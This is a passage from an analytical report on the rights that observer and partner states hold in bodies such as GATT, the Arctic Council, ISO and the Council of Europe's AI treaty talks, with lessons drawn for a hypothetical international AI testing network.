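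The merger took a while. *Key Documents Signed at the SCO Summit* (2025), a list from the Kazakh news agency Kazinform, includes a decision on the new status among the papers from Tianjin. Ten months later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, still spoke of the single category for all 17 states as something to announce at the next summit (Кашеварова, *17 странам присвоят статус партнеров ШОС, сообщил Лавров*, 2026). That summit, in Bishkek, ended on 1 September 2026. SCO's *The Council of Heads of State* lists a protocol amending the organization's charter among the 28 documents the leaders approved there, and BelTA's *SCO leaders sign documents on cooperation at Bishkek summit* (2026) confirms that the protocol introduces the partner category.

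States with the same title may have different rights. Each dialogue partner signs a memorandum with the SCO that sets out its basic rights, its duties and the fields in which it will cooperate. It may then attend specialist, ministerial and expert meetings in those fields. If the new partners keep this arrangement, a state whose memorandum covers only tourism and transport will have no right to attend a meeting on AI, while another partner may have one. This could soon matter because, according to BelTA, the Bishkek summit also agreed on a concept for regional data centres, computing capacity and an AI industry.

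### Documents, and information owed in return

For a state that wants a test method, a body's documents are often more useful than its meetings. Under the 1993 GATT decision, observers could read the main document series, attend working parties, and ask the secretariat for technical help in understanding how the system worked. The decision excluded them only from the budget committee.

The Arctic Council's rules give observers much less access to documents. Thirty days before ministers meet, the state in the chair sends the revised agenda and explanatory documents to the Arctic states and to the Permanent Participants, which are organizations of Arctic indigenous peoples. Observers are not on that list. They may submit relevant documents to working groups, but no rule entitles them to receive any. The chair may release a meeting's papers more widely only after officials from every Arctic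 state approve. Working groups may well send observers their drafts anyway, because it is hard for scientists to comment usefully on a text they haven't seen.

Access to meeting papers does not bring access to sensitive files. SCO member states cooperate against terrorism through the Regional Anti-Terrorist Structure. Sputnik describes a dialogue partner's right as attending meetings and forums, which gives it no claim to see the Structure's data on suspects. A state that wanted that data would need a separate agreement. An outsider would probably also need one to see forensic files on AI incidents, whatever its title.

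None of this obliges an observer to disclose its own accidents or failures. The 1993 GATT decision required a description of trade policy, but mainly to prepare the observer for membership. Two farm-product treaties that took effect alongside the WTO in 1995, the International Dairy Agreement and the International Bovine Meat Agreement, tied observer status to information more directly. Each let its council invite outside governments to observe. The clause, reproduced in Law Insider's *Admission of observers*, allowed the council to set rules on observers' rights and obligations, "in particular with respect to the provision of information".

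The phrase follows both "rights" and "obligations", so it seems to let a council decide both what figures an observer received and what figures the observer had to supply. A large stock of butter in a country outside the agreement can depress the price for every dairy exporter inside it, so members had good reason to ask about the stock before letting that country's delegate hear their plans. But the clause only permitted such rules, so a council could also have invited an observer without asking for any figures.

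The 1949 wheat agreement left less to the council's discretion. Its text is in Papers Past, New Zealand's online archive of old newspapers and official papers. A country that the council recognized as an irregular exporter or importer of wheat could become a non-voting member and send one representative to meetings if it accepted the obligations in Article VIII and paid whatever fee the council set. Intergovernmental organizations such as the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization could also send a non-voting representative, and the clause did not require them to pay the fee or accept the obligations.

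This would be a good model for an AI body that worries about silent observers. Members could put the duty to report incidents in a separate article and require non-voting states to accept that article but not the rest. To keep out trivial reports, the article could require a notice, with the cause and the fix, only when an incident passed an agreed threshold. The wheat council also shows that states can separate duties from voting rights, and a state may well accept duties without a vote if the meetings are useful enough.

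### Speaking and proposing

Observers at GATT spoke after the members on each point. In the Arctic Council's working groups, they speak after the Arctic states and the Permanent Participants, and only if the chair lets them. At ministerial meetings, the rules allow them only written statements. Speaking order can matter a good deal in diplomacy, because the members may have committed themselves in front of one another before an observer speaks. It matters less in a technical group. If an Indian engineer points out that a cyber test counts the same security hole twice, the members will probably fix the test even if the engineer spoke last.

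Outsiders have a harder time raising a new subject. The rulebooks mostly let only members set the agenda, which means deciding which questions and draft texts an organization takes up. Any full party to GATT could propose an item for a session's agenda up to six weeks before the meeting, but the rule did not mention observers. The Arctic Council is stricter, because its members normally may not discuss a matter that is not on the agenda. Only Arctic states and Permanent Participants may propose extra items for a ministerial meeting, and they must do so 60 days ahead.

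An observer at the Arctic Council can still propose a project if an Arctic state or a Permanent Participant agrees to put it forward. Observers' total contributions to a project may not exceed those of the Arctic states unless senior officials decide otherwise. If the Arctic states put $400,000 into a study of melting permafrost, China, Japan and every other observer could add at most $400,000 between them. This limit keeps the Arctic states in control of a project's direction, but it also means that some projects only an observer wants to fund will never start.

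An AI body would have to consider a similar ceiling on the share any associate can contribute before it let a rival supply computing time. Large test runs are expensive, and whoever pays for them tends to have a say in what they measure. If members set the ceiling too low, however, they would turn away the contribution that makes an associate worth having.

The Permanent Participants are an exception. They may attend every meeting, add items to the agenda and propose projects, and the rules provide for their "active participation and full consultation", but only the eight Arctic states decide. An organization can therefore give a group almost complete agenda-setting rights and still keep the final decision for its members. The Arctic states did so because indigenous peoples live with the results of these decisions, which is a stronger claim than a rival state could make. But the same wording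 would work just as well for an Indian institute that the Network's members trusted to suggest tests but did not want to give a veto.

ISO's directives allow ordinary observers to do more. A national standards body may propose a new standard on its own, even if it only observes the committee concerned. The proposal goes ahead only if the committee's participating members accept it and several of them commit experts to the work.

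### Taking part in decisions

The vote is the last right that organizations grant, but it does not always matter much. When Switzerland joined GATT provisionally in the late 1950s, the treaty's wording prevented the other parties from giving it full voting rights. They noted that "in the normal course of business this is not very important". The parties seldom held formal votes, and the chairman usually just took the sense of the meeting, which a Swiss delegate could influence by arguing well.

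This example supports only limited conclusions, because Switzerland was on its way to full membership and the others had every reason to keep it content. A chairman who judges agreement without a vote also pays most attention to those who could cause trouble by objecting. In the Arctic Council, where all eight states must agree, any of them can block a decision, but observers cannot. Although a consensus rule removes the need to count votes, it therefore widens the gap between members and observers in one respect. A state without a vote lacks a veto in a body of ten that decides by consensus, but only one vote in 38 in a body of 38 that decides by majority.

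How much the lack of a vote matters depends on what a state wants from the seat. An institute can use a test protocol it did not help approve, and a warning about a faulty model is just as useful to a hospital whose government had no say in sending it. A vote matters more for decisions such as whom else to admit, whether to publish a result, and which of two test methods to adopt as the common one.

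At ISO, an observing member has no vote inside the committee, but if it is a full member of ISO it may still vote on the draft circulated for national comment and on the final draft. By then, experts from the participating members have usually spent a year or more on the text, and there is little left to change. A state with views on how to test a model would probably gain more from a place in the group that writes the first draft than from a vote on the final one.

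### The right committee

The OECD offers three grades of partial membership in its committees and projects. An invitee attends particular meetings. A participant has a standing invitation to a body's work but takes no part in its decisions. An associate works in a body on much the same terms as OECD members, but the status gives it no say in the rest of the organization.

The best-known associates work on tax. In 2016 the OECD let non-member countries join its project against tax avoidance by multinational companies, under the name Inclusive Framework on Base Erosion and Profit Shifting. More than 140 countries and territories now take part. Those outside the OECD, including China and India, do so on an equal footing with its members, so they can help decide international tax rules without a seat on the OECD's council. In exchange, they commit to minimum standards and pay an annual fee.

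This pattern seems the most promising for the Network, because an associate in one series of tests could help choose the method as well as run the tests. Unlike some test methods, however, a tax rule against profit shifting can't help anyone build a better weapon, and it works better when more countries apply it. Members would therefore be more wary of giving associates equal footing in a group working on how to draw out a model's hacking ability than in one working on error bars.

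Other organizations let specialists into a committee without giving their governments any status. GATT sometimes invited a government with no observer seat to a subsidiary meeting because it had a direct stake in the subject, as with Algeria, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria when members examined those countries' trade agreements with the European Economic Community. The GATT Council, not the subsidiary body, issued these invitations. In the Arctic Council, the chair of a working group may invite any person or organization with useful expertise to particular meetings if the Arctic states in the group agree. Arctic Council observers are also meant to contribute mainly in working groups, and the Arctic Council's manual for observers lists their past contributions as scientific expertise, information and money.

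A committee's rules can also differ from those of its parent organization. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2019)469* (2019) contains proposed rules for the WTO's Committee on Trade Facilitation, which deals with customs procedures. The committee would follow the rules of the WTO's General Council, apart from a list of exceptions, so an observer would have to check both sets of rules.

For sharing test methods, getting into the right committee matters more than holding a title such as observer or associate. The title still helps an institute that plans to build its own tests on a joint method and needs to hear about next year's corrections, because it gives the institute a claim to attend again.

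### Losing the seat

An observer's claim to attend can be weak. In 1965 GATT's parties let the Republic of China, the government on Taiwan, send observers, and their chairman stressed that this did not affect anyone's position on recognizing it. In 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing. GATT's parties had agreed to follow the UN on such political questions, so they stopped admitting Taiwan's representatives, though nobody had accused them of breaking a GATT rule. Taiwan's representatives returned as observers in 1992, under the name Chinese Taipei, while a working party considered their application for membership.

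Arctic observers have even less security on paper. The council must suspend an observer whose activities conflict with the council's founding declaration or rules. Otherwise, observer status lasts only "for such time as consensus exists among Ministers", which, read literally, allows any one of eight governments to end it. An observer in an AI body with such a clause might hesitate to publish unfavourable test results for a powerful member's model. The initial five-year term that GATT offered observers from 1993 would be a safer basis for a joint testing programme, which can easily take two years to produce a method that others want to use.

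ISO can reclassify a participating member as an observer if it keeps missing meetings and votes. This sanction is unusual, and it also helps the other members see who is still doing the work.

### What happens outside the rules

Rulebooks don't show how often a chair lets observers speak, or whether a working group's secretary sends them every draft. They also leave out most of what happens before a meeting. In 1994 the chairman of the GATT Council called informal consultations ahead of its meetings a useful practice and hoped for more of them. The Arctic Council's rules are a partial exception, since they allow the heads of the eight states' delegations to meet privately whenever they like.

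Informal practice can make a seat less useful than the rules suggest, if members settle the test settings over dinner and only announce them at the meeting. It can also make a seat more useful, because a British tester who has worked with an Indian colleague for two years may send over a corrected script the same evening without checking India's grade of membership.

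## What attendance and access data show about influence

The Arctic Council gives all its observers much the same rights, and its published participant lists show who uses them. Knecht (2017), in *The Politics of Arctic International Cooperation*, introduced a dataset on who took part in the council's meetings from 1998 to 2015. Knecht's chapter *Exploring Different Levels of Stakeholder Activity in International Institutions* (2017) uses attendance records for the same years and finds that observers differed widely in how often they went to working groups, with some described as "late bloomers" and others as "overachievers".

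The observers all held the same status, so status can't explain why some attended more often than others, and it isn't clear what does. In a thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, Ykema used documents and attendance figures to test several theories of why states cooperate. The theory that fit best was that observers take part to promote new norms, such as a larger role for states outside the Arctic. But it fit the observers that attended most often no better than the rest.

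Polar Connection's *Trends Among the Arctic Council Observers, 2015-2017* reports that about 25 observer states and organizations attended most meetings, alongside the eight Arctic states and six Permanent Participants. Yet the only observer leading a project was the Nordic Environment Finance Corporation, which Polar Connection regards as an extension of the Nordic member states. Leading a project is a demanding measure of influence, since an observer can also improve a study by pointing out a mistake in it. Still, when so few of the observers who attend regularly lead projects, attendance is weak evidence of influence.

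Money might change that. NAADSN's *China's Strategic Objectives in the Arctic Region* (2026) argues that Arctic states would find it hard to justify refusing a project that China offered to fund generously, and that China would then have considerable power over the project's goals. This is a prediction, and the ceiling on observers' contributions would limit how much power a rich observer could gain this way.

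### Attendance before admission

*Actor participation in the Arctic Council, 1998–2025* (Ivanova, 2026) updates the record with a new dataset of 171 meetings: 14 of ministers, 45 of senior officials, and 112 of working groups and task forces. Ivanova also found a few errors in Knecht's data, which omit the World Wide Fund for Nature from a 1999 meeting and the European Union from one in 2014.

A more important difference is that Knecht's data leave out guests who attended before they had a formal status. China took part in senior officials' meetings from November 2007 and Japan from November 2009, but neither became an observer until 2013. Ivanova's data show that China had been attending for more than five years by then, whereas a researcher using only Knecht's data might conclude that China started attending because it became an observer.

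The longer record has gaps too. Where a participant list is missing, Ivanova relies on the minutes, which mention only those who spoke. The dataset marks everyone else as unknown, because observers often attend without speaking. It also leaves out the working groups on sustainable development and on Arctic plants and animals, because they lack reliable public records.

Absence is also hard to interpret. In April 2014 Canada and the United States, both full members, skipped a task force meeting in Moscow to protest Russia's annexation of Crimea. Observers need an invitation, and the chair may limit the size of their delegations, so an observer's poor attendance may reflect the members' wishes as much as its own. Since 2022, the council has held fewer of its usual high-level meetings and much of the activity has moved to working groups, so a count of ministerial meetings alone would make it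 look as if observers had lost interest.

### What access is worth to NGOs

Attendance lists can't show whether anyone changed a decision. Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues (2015) put that question to non-governmental organizations (NGOs) in a survey for *NGO Influence in International Organizations*. Like observer states, NGOs have no vote.

The theory is that NGOs trade information for access to officials. Officials need expertise and want to know how people will react to a decision, and NGOs can provide both. NGOs present what they know in a way that suits their cause, and officials can't check all of it, so decisions move somewhat in the NGOs' direction.

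Between December 2011 and July 2012, Tallberg and colleagues surveyed NGOs involved in the United Nations, the UN Environment Programme, the African Union, the Council of Europe and the Organization of American States. They approached a random sample of 900 NGOs, and 423 completed the survey. Each NGO rated its own impact on policy from 1 to 10. It also reported how often it supplied expertise or information about the people affected, and how many opportunities it had to take part.

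| Organization | NGOs in the main analysis | Gain in influence from no access to many opportunities | Effect of supplying information |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | 173 | 1.6 points | Higher influence, partly through better access |
| UNEP | 55 | 3.3 points | Higher influence through better access |
| Three regional organizations | 57 | 3.6 points | No clear effect |

At the UN, NGOs that supplied information very often rated their own influence about 2.3 points higher than those that supplied none. Neither a large staff nor public campaigning helped consistently in any of the organizations.

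These are the NGOs' own ratings, which may be too high. Tallberg and colleagues found that groups with a motive to exaggerate, such as those that depend on membership fees, did not give themselves clearly higher scores. This makes it less likely that one type of NGO distorted the results, but all of them could still have overrated themselves. The researchers also interviewed 19 UN officials and national representatives, who mostly named expertise and good contacts as the sources of NGO influence.

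The survey also can't show which came first, because it asked about information, access and influence at the same time. Officials may have given more access to NGOs that already had influence. The regional result is fragile too. When Tallberg and colleagues allowed for the subjects each NGO worked on, only 28 NGOs remained in the analysis and the effect of access was no longer statistically clear.

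The survey's measure of access included both formal rights and informal contact, so an NGO with no accreditation but a friend in the secretariat could report many opportunities to take part. The results therefore support getting into the discussion by any route, but they don't show how much formal status adds.

### From NGOs to governments

Like an NGO, an observer state can trade useful findings for access. If India's testers found that a joint cyber test gave different scores on two kinds of computer, the Network's members would have a good reason to invite them back. However, observer states differ from NGOs in several ways that weaken the comparison.

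NGOs usually share information because they want people to act on it, whereas a government may want to hide why one of its companies' models failed. Members may suspect an environmental group of exaggerating, but they rarely worry that it will use a draft protocol to build a weapon. They may have that worry about a rival state, so it could bring excellent information and still get little access in return.

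A large staff did not consistently help NGOs, but governments have ways to exert influence besides an observer seat. A state can offer members money, market access or military support, and its ambassador can call a member's foreign ministry just before a meeting. If members then change their positions, the observer seat may have played no part.

Tallberg and colleagues suggest that information mattered less in the regional organizations partly because NGOs there worked more on human rights and security, where governments are reluctant to give up control, while those at UNEP worked more on science and the environment. This explanation may also apply to states. AI testing involves both kinds of subject, so an outside institute's expertise would probably get it more access to statistical work than to cyber tests.

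### How common partial membership is

Direct evidence on states is thinner. In *Porous organizational boundaries and associated states*, Hofmann, Andreska and colleagues (2023) studied states formally linked to, but not members of, three regional organizations. They counted the states that made lasting contributions in 2022 and sorted them into three groups: payrollers, which give general funds, staff or troops; sponsors, which give money tied to their own aims; and advisors, which supply expertise.

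| Organization | Full members | Partial members | Payrollers | Sponsors | Advisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | 55 | 88 | 15 | 11 | 8 |
| NATO | 30 | 40 | 13 | 3 | 7 |
| OAS | 35 | 70 | 3 | 17 | 1 |

In all three, partial members outnumbered full ones, but only 78 of the 198 partial memberships (39%) came with a lasting contribution. The rest may have helped in ways the count doesn't include, such as a single donation or a good suggestion. Even so, an AI body that admits observers without asking anything of them can expect many to contribute little.

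Hofmann and colleagues argue that some contributors influence these organizations more than some full members do. Their examples of the largest contributors are reasonable evidence that such influence exists, but they don't show how much influence a typical partial member has, or whether the largest contributors could have gained the same influence without any formal status.

For a wider count, researchers can use Correlates of War's *Intergovernmental Organizations (v3)*, a dataset on state membership in such organizations from 1815 to 2014. It codes full members as 1, associate members as 2 and observers as 3, according to the documentation for *state_year_format3*, a table in igoR, a software package for using the data. Pevehouse and Nordstrom's (2003) *Codebook for Correlates of War 2 International Governmental Organizations Data Set* describes the same codes for an earlier version, which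 lists 495 organizations.

The original dataset, from 1970, did not record observers. Hofmann and colleagues date the first associates in the data to 1948, when the United States and Canada were linked to the organization that later became the OECD. A graph of observers over time would therefore show a steep rise after the 1960s, partly because more states became observers and partly because researchers began to record them.

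The dataset also leaves out bodies that other international organizations set up, so an associate that works in one such body but has no status in the parent organization would not appear. The data therefore miss some of the single-committee seats that would suit AI testing best.

### What the usual comparisons miss

Many researchers have studied whether two states cooperate more when they belong to the same international organizations. The version of the Correlates of War data made for this purpose counts a joint membership only when both states are full members. If the United States is a full member of an organization and India is an observer, Pevehouse and Nordstrom code the pair as having no joint membership, just as they would if India had no status there.

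Suppose that pairs of full members cooperate on 10 projects a year, pairs with one observer on 7, and unconnected pairs on 4. If a third of the pairs coded as having no joint membership include an observer, that group averages 5 projects. Full membership then appears to add 5 projects instead of 6, and the results don't show the 3 extra projects associated with observer status.

Hofmann and colleagues cite a 2007 study of trade under GATT, by Judith Goldstein and others, as an early example of research on states with partial rights. It found that the agreement substantially increased trade for countries with rights and obligations under it, including many that were not formal members. This is encouraging for associates, because it suggests that a state can benefit from an agreement without full membership. It provides much less evidence about observers, who may attend meetings and receive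 documents but have no rights or duties in the agreement itself.

There seems to be no comparable estimate of how much observer status increases the sharing of safety information or the chance of later full membership. Any effect on membership would be hard to interpret. The WTO expects its observers to apply for membership, so many will join because they had already planned to, while Arctic Council observers can't become members at all. A study that combined the two would mostly measure the difference in their membership rules.

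### Separating the seat from the interest

States that ask for a seat usually care about the subject already, so they differ from other states before they join. Researchers call this a selection problem. A government that wants to observe an AI testing body probably has an institute, a budget and engineers who read every published protocol. It would learn more than an uninterested government even if the members turned it down. Members also choose whom to admit, and they tend to prefer states they already trust and work with.

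Comparing observers with states that never applied would therefore exaggerate the value of the seat. It is better to compare them with similar states that applied and had to wait. Suppose five states become observers and five others wait two years. Before the decision, members sent each of the ten states 4 unpublished documents a year. Afterwards they send 9 to each observer and 7 to each state still waiting, because everyone has become more interested in AI. The observers receive 5 more documents a year than before, but only 2 of those are due to the seat.

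This works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same path, which is doubtful if members make the least trusted applicants wait. Researchers could also look for seats that a state gained or lost for unrelated reasons, as when Taiwan stopped being invited to the World Health Organization's assembly because of politics. The European Union is another possible comparison. Ivanova notes that it has attended most Arctic Council meetings without ever becoming a formal observer. But some EU members are Arctic states, so it is hardly a typical outsider.

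Whichever groups it compares, the study would need a better outcome measure than attendance. To measure influence, researchers could compare drafts from before and after an observer's comments and check whether a member had already asked for the same change. To measure access to information, they would need to know how long before publication the observer received each document. For incident warnings, they could also ask whether anyone fixed a system because of the warning.

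The AI bodies could collect such records from the start, which would be much easier than reconstructing them from old minutes. If more outside institutes wanted to join a series of joint tests than the Network had room for, it could also draw lots among those it was willing to admit and give the others places in the next series. With so few institutes, one draw would show little, but after several rounds the members would have a fairer estimate of how much difference a place makes than the older organizations can offer.

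## Cases in which non-members shaped or failed to shape decisions

The Council of Europe's AI treaty has an unusually full set of drafts that can be searched for non-members' influence. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence negotiated the treaty, the first binding international one on AI, between 2022 and 2024. The United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico and the Holy See took part as observers. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists six more non-member states among the drafters: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay. None of these states had a vote.

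*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructs the Council of Europe talks from documents and seven interviews, mostly with participants. The United States and the European Commission dominated the talks, though neither is a member of the Council of Europe. The Commission negotiated for 27 voting members, while the American delegation could count only on the votes of members it could persuade, such as the United Kingdom.

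### Who could help write the treaty

The Americans' first success was a change in procedure. In January 2023 the news site Euractiv reported that the United States had asked for the drafting to take place behind closed doors to keep countries' positions from the public. According to Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence*, which summarizes that report, the committee never formally agreed to this, but the Council of Europe's secretariat recorded the American proposal in the minutes as if it had.

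From then on, only states that might sign the treaty could join the drafting group. American diplomats, who were observers, helped to write the text. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society observers call for an effective Council of Europe Convention* explains that the organization's staff, who were also official observers, could attend only the plenary sessions. The committee did send drafts to civil society groups for comment, but Hoxtell found that they had little time to respond and often had to repeat their comments aloud in the plenary to be sure that anyone had noticed them.

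Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes objected in Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) that the committee had closed its meetings "at the urging of non-Member States" and against its own terms of reference. They also pointed out that the Council of Europe had drafted its 2001 cybercrime convention in much the same way, so the idea was not purely American. Officials told Hoxtell that delegations' positions had been leaking and that closed meetings allowed franker talk. The United States proposed the change but needed members to accept it. Some EU governments took the American side, and the Commission, which had at first preferred open drafting, gave way.

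### The dispute over private companies

The most important dispute was whether the treaty should bind private companies, which build nearly all frontier models. American negotiators would accept rules for public authorities and for companies working on their behalf, but not for the private sector in general. Congress was still debating its own rules, and the Biden administration could not impose them by executive order. Industry also opposed binding the private sector in general. In its *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024), published on 24 January while the committee was meeting in Strasbourg, the American software industry association SIIA urged the secretary of state not to give up regulatory authority to "an unelected European body".

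The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a state opted out. In the spring of 2023 the United States proposed covering them only if a state opted in. Under the American wording, which Euractiv printed in *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023), a state "may" declare how far the treaty applied beyond AI systems used by the state or on its behalf. A government that made no declaration would have no obligations for its companies, and would avoid the embarrassment of publicly exempting them from a human rights treaty.

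Five Council of Europe drafts show how the wording developed. The committee's chair proposed the *Zero Draft* (2022) and prepared the *Revised Zero Draft* (2023) with the secretariat. The *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) appeared about a month after the American proposal. In December the committee published the unresolved options in the *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The final session in March produced the *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence* (2024).

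| Draft | Private companies | National security |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Covered, like public bodies | Only national defence is outside the treaty |
| January 2023 | Still covered, but their main duties depend on existing law | Only national defence is outside the treaty |
| July 2023 | The article on scope no longer mentions them | Exceptions only where existing law already allows them |
| December 2023 | Three options, from full coverage to separate, weaker duties | Four options, each allowing some exemption |
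| March 2024 | Each state must address the risks, but chooses how | Exempt, on the understanding that states respect international law |

The final Article 3 falls between the two positions. Every party must "address risks and impacts" from AI in the private sector. It can either apply the treaty's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. The Commission argued successfully for the compulsory declaration, which the American proposal lacked. Hoxtell still counts the result as a victory for the opt-in, which seems fair because a government can call almost anything an appropriate measure.

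In ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, civil society groups asked for equal coverage of the public and private sectors and no blanket exemption for national security. They got neither, but they did win a duty to assess AI systems' effects on human rights and a statement that exempt security activities should respect international law. The groups achieved these changes to the text by argument, with no vote and no place in the drafting group, but the treaty's scope stayed as the governments wanted it.

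It is not always clear from a change in the treaty's text who wanted it. The June 2022 draft banned some practices outright, such as social scoring that decides who gets essential services. By January 2023 the list of bans was gone, and the March 2024 text only requires each state to assess whether it needs a ban. American officials may well have been pleased, but the European Commission did not want a treaty that conflicted with the list of banned practices the EU was then negotiating for the AI Act, its main law on AI.

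### Was it the seat or the signature?

Even without an observer seat, the United States might have got its way on companies simply because the members wanted its signature. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if the treaty bound companies. Euractiv found that the secretariat accepted an opt-in for companies to attract as many signatories as possible. An anonymous source added that the secretariat also hoped for American money to promote the treaty, as with the cybercrime convention.

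Mexico and the Holy See had the same status as the United States, but nobody seems to credit either with a comparable change. This suggests that the status alone did not give the United States its influence.

The EU also gave up little by accepting a weak treaty, because companies operating there would have to obey the AI Act anyway. In early 2023, the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, described the goal as a flexible convention consistent with the AI Act. Germany, France, Spain and several other EU governments preferred a treaty with many signatories to a stricter one with few.

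Even so, the seat probably affected the wording. The Americans first tried to leave companies out altogether, then proposed the opt-in after the EU objected. An ambassador could have delivered the threat not to sign, but finding a sentence that both sides could accept required people in the drafting group.

According to Hoxtell, US officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly so that a government such as China's could not join without accepting limits on its security services. They failed because EU governments regard security as their own responsibility and gave the Commission no mandate to include it. In December 2023, one option exempted activities that protected "essential" security interests "if" they complied with international law. By March, the word "essential" had been removed and the condition had become an "understanding". Hoxtell's account of the American position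 relies on interviews conducted more than a year later, and none of the December options would have covered national security in full. Still, the case suggests that members will risk losing an important non-member's signature to protect powers they care about enough.

### What the members got in return

The United States signed the treaty on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely that the Trump administration will ratify it. The members weakened the rules on companies to get the American signature, but the treaty may never bind the American government.

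The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories: the EU and 20 states, including Canada, Israel, Japan, the United Kingdom and Uruguay. Albania signed most recently, on 15 June 2026. Only the EU has ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe members, and the EU's does not count towards those three.

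Three parties have declared how they will deal with companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to them, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan pressed hardest for this choice, but the Dutch database lists no declaration from any of them. They can still make one when they ratify.

China, India and Russia took no part in the negotiations, so the case shows only how much a powerful, friendly country can influence decisions without a vote. A rival would probably face more suspicion, and China's record in older organizations is better evidence of how a rival would fare.

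### China in the Arctic Council

Since becoming an observer at the Arctic Council in 2013, China has wanted the Arctic states to accept that it has legitimate interests in the region. Its 2018 white paper on the Arctic calls China a "near-Arctic state" and claims the rights that international law gives all states to navigate, fish and do research there. Chinese scientists and officials have had to pursue this aim mostly through technical work in the council's working groups.

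One example is the Arctic Council's project on migratory birds. Many shorebirds that nest in Alaska and Siberia stop to feed on the mudflats of China's Yellow Sea coast, and developers had turned much of that coast into dry land. Conservation officials in the Arctic could do little for these birds without China's help. In January 2018 the Chinese government announced strict limits on commercial land reclamation. Conservation groups had been asking for such limits for years, so the council deserves little of the credit. But if anyone used China's observer status to influence policy, it was the members, who wanted China to change its policy.

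It is hard to find a decision by Arctic Council ministers whose wording changed because China asked. China may still have had an effect, since a scientist's correction to a draft assessment usually leaves no public trace. China had much more say in a negotiation outside the council. In 2015 the five states with coasts on the Arctic Ocean agreed to keep their own fishing fleets out of its central waters for the time being. This would have achieved little if Chinese or Korean boats had gone there instead, so the five invited China, Iceland, Japan, South Korea and the EU to negotiate a wider agreement.

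China and nine other parties signed the Central Arctic Ocean fisheries agreement in 2018, promising not to fish commercially in the area for at least 16 years. The agreement could take effect only when all ten had ratified it, and China was the last to do so, in 2021. China is only an observer in the Arctic Council, where eight governments make the decisions, but it had a veto over the fisheries agreement because the coastal states needed its fleet to stay away.

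### China at GATT

China wanted full membership in GATT. The Republic of China had been one of the original parties, but its government withdrew in 1950 after moving to Taiwan. The government in Beijing sent observers to GATT's 1982 session and began attending its Council meetings two years later. In July 1986 it asked to resume China's original seat and sought the easier terms GATT gave developing countries.

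The Uruguay Round, the negotiation that created the WTO, began two months later. The ministers who launched it let China take part because it had announced its wish to join, but they allowed only full parties to negotiate new rules or changes to existing ones. Chinese negotiators could bargain over tariffs and follow the rest of the talks. China signed the round's final act in 1994 but had not agreed terms of entry when the WTO opened in 1995, so it was not a founding member.

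China joined the WTO in December 2001, on stricter terms than most members. For 12 years, other members could restrict surges of imports from China more easily than surges from one another. China also revised many of its laws to prepare for membership. Fifteen years of meetings therefore changed China's rules far more than GATT's.

China, a GATT observer without a vote, did in effect determine the order in which it and Taiwan could enter. When GATT's Council agreed in 1992 to consider Taiwan's application, its chairman announced an understanding that members would approve China's entry first. Members kept to it, and Taiwan joined three weeks after China. China's influence probably came from its economic and diplomatic importance, since no rule gave observers a say.

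Textiles were another exception. China joined GATT's Multi-Fibre Arrangement, which set quotas on clothing and fabric, as a full participant in January 1984, almost 18 years before it joined the WTO. Importing countries wanted to limit sales from China, a very large exporter, and that was easier with China inside the arrangement.

### The Pacific Islands Forum

The Pacific Islands Forum has 18 members, including Australia and New Zealand. Its leaders normally hold talks with dialogue partners such as the United States, China and Japan around their annual meeting. Taiwan takes part separately as a development partner, under a 1992 arrangement that China wants to end.

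In August 2024, at the end of a summit in Tonga, the Forum published a communiqué that reaffirmed the arrangement with Taiwan. China's special envoy to the Pacific, Qian Bo, complained to journalists about the passage. The Forum then took the communiqué down and reissued it without the passage. The sequence doesn't prove that the complaint caused the change, but outsiders rarely see text removed so soon after they object to it.

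The next summit was in Honiara, the capital of Solomon Islands, which had switched its recognition from Taiwan to China in 2019. The Solomon Islands government postponed the talks with partners until 2026, so 21 dialogue partners, including China and the United States, did not attend the September 2025 meeting, and neither did Taiwan. CSIS's *Pacific Islands Forum 2025* (2025) interprets the postponement as a likely compromise after China pressed for Taiwan's exclusion. The foreign minister, Peter Shanel Agovaka, denied this. In PMN's *Solomon Islands stands by PIF partner ban*, he blamed the Forum's secretariat for not carrying out commitments that leaders had made in Tonga.

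The partners had little chance to contest the decision. *Pacific leaders’ Ocean of Peace is disturbed by pushy Beijing rule maker*, an opinion article from ANU National Security College, calls it essentially unilateral. The other members' foreign ministers discussed it only after Solomon Islands had made it, and RNZ (2025) reported from their August meeting that they accepted it. Members also lost out. The president of French Polynesia, Moetai Brotherson, told Fotheringham, a reporter in Honiara, that some partners had planned big announcements that they could no longer make there.

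If China did want this outcome, it gave up its own place at the summit to get it, which was probably a small loss. Taiwan no longer had an embassy in Honiara, but China did, and RNZ's *Luxon leaves Pacific Islands Forum with assurances on peace, dialogue partner framework* (2025) reports that the Chinese embassy spent the week posting reminders of China's investments on Facebook.

The leaders changed the partners' status before they went home. NewsDay's *Pacific leaders agree new summit rules after China, Taiwan bans* reports that states will have to apply to attend future summits as strategic partners. According to Ligaiula, another reporter in Honiara, strategic partners keep their yearly talks with the leaders, while sectoral partners may join only technical discussions in the fields they contribute to. Both kinds of partner must report every year, and the Forum will review them every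 four years. If a partner neglects its obligations, the Forum can move it to the other group, suspend it or end its status.

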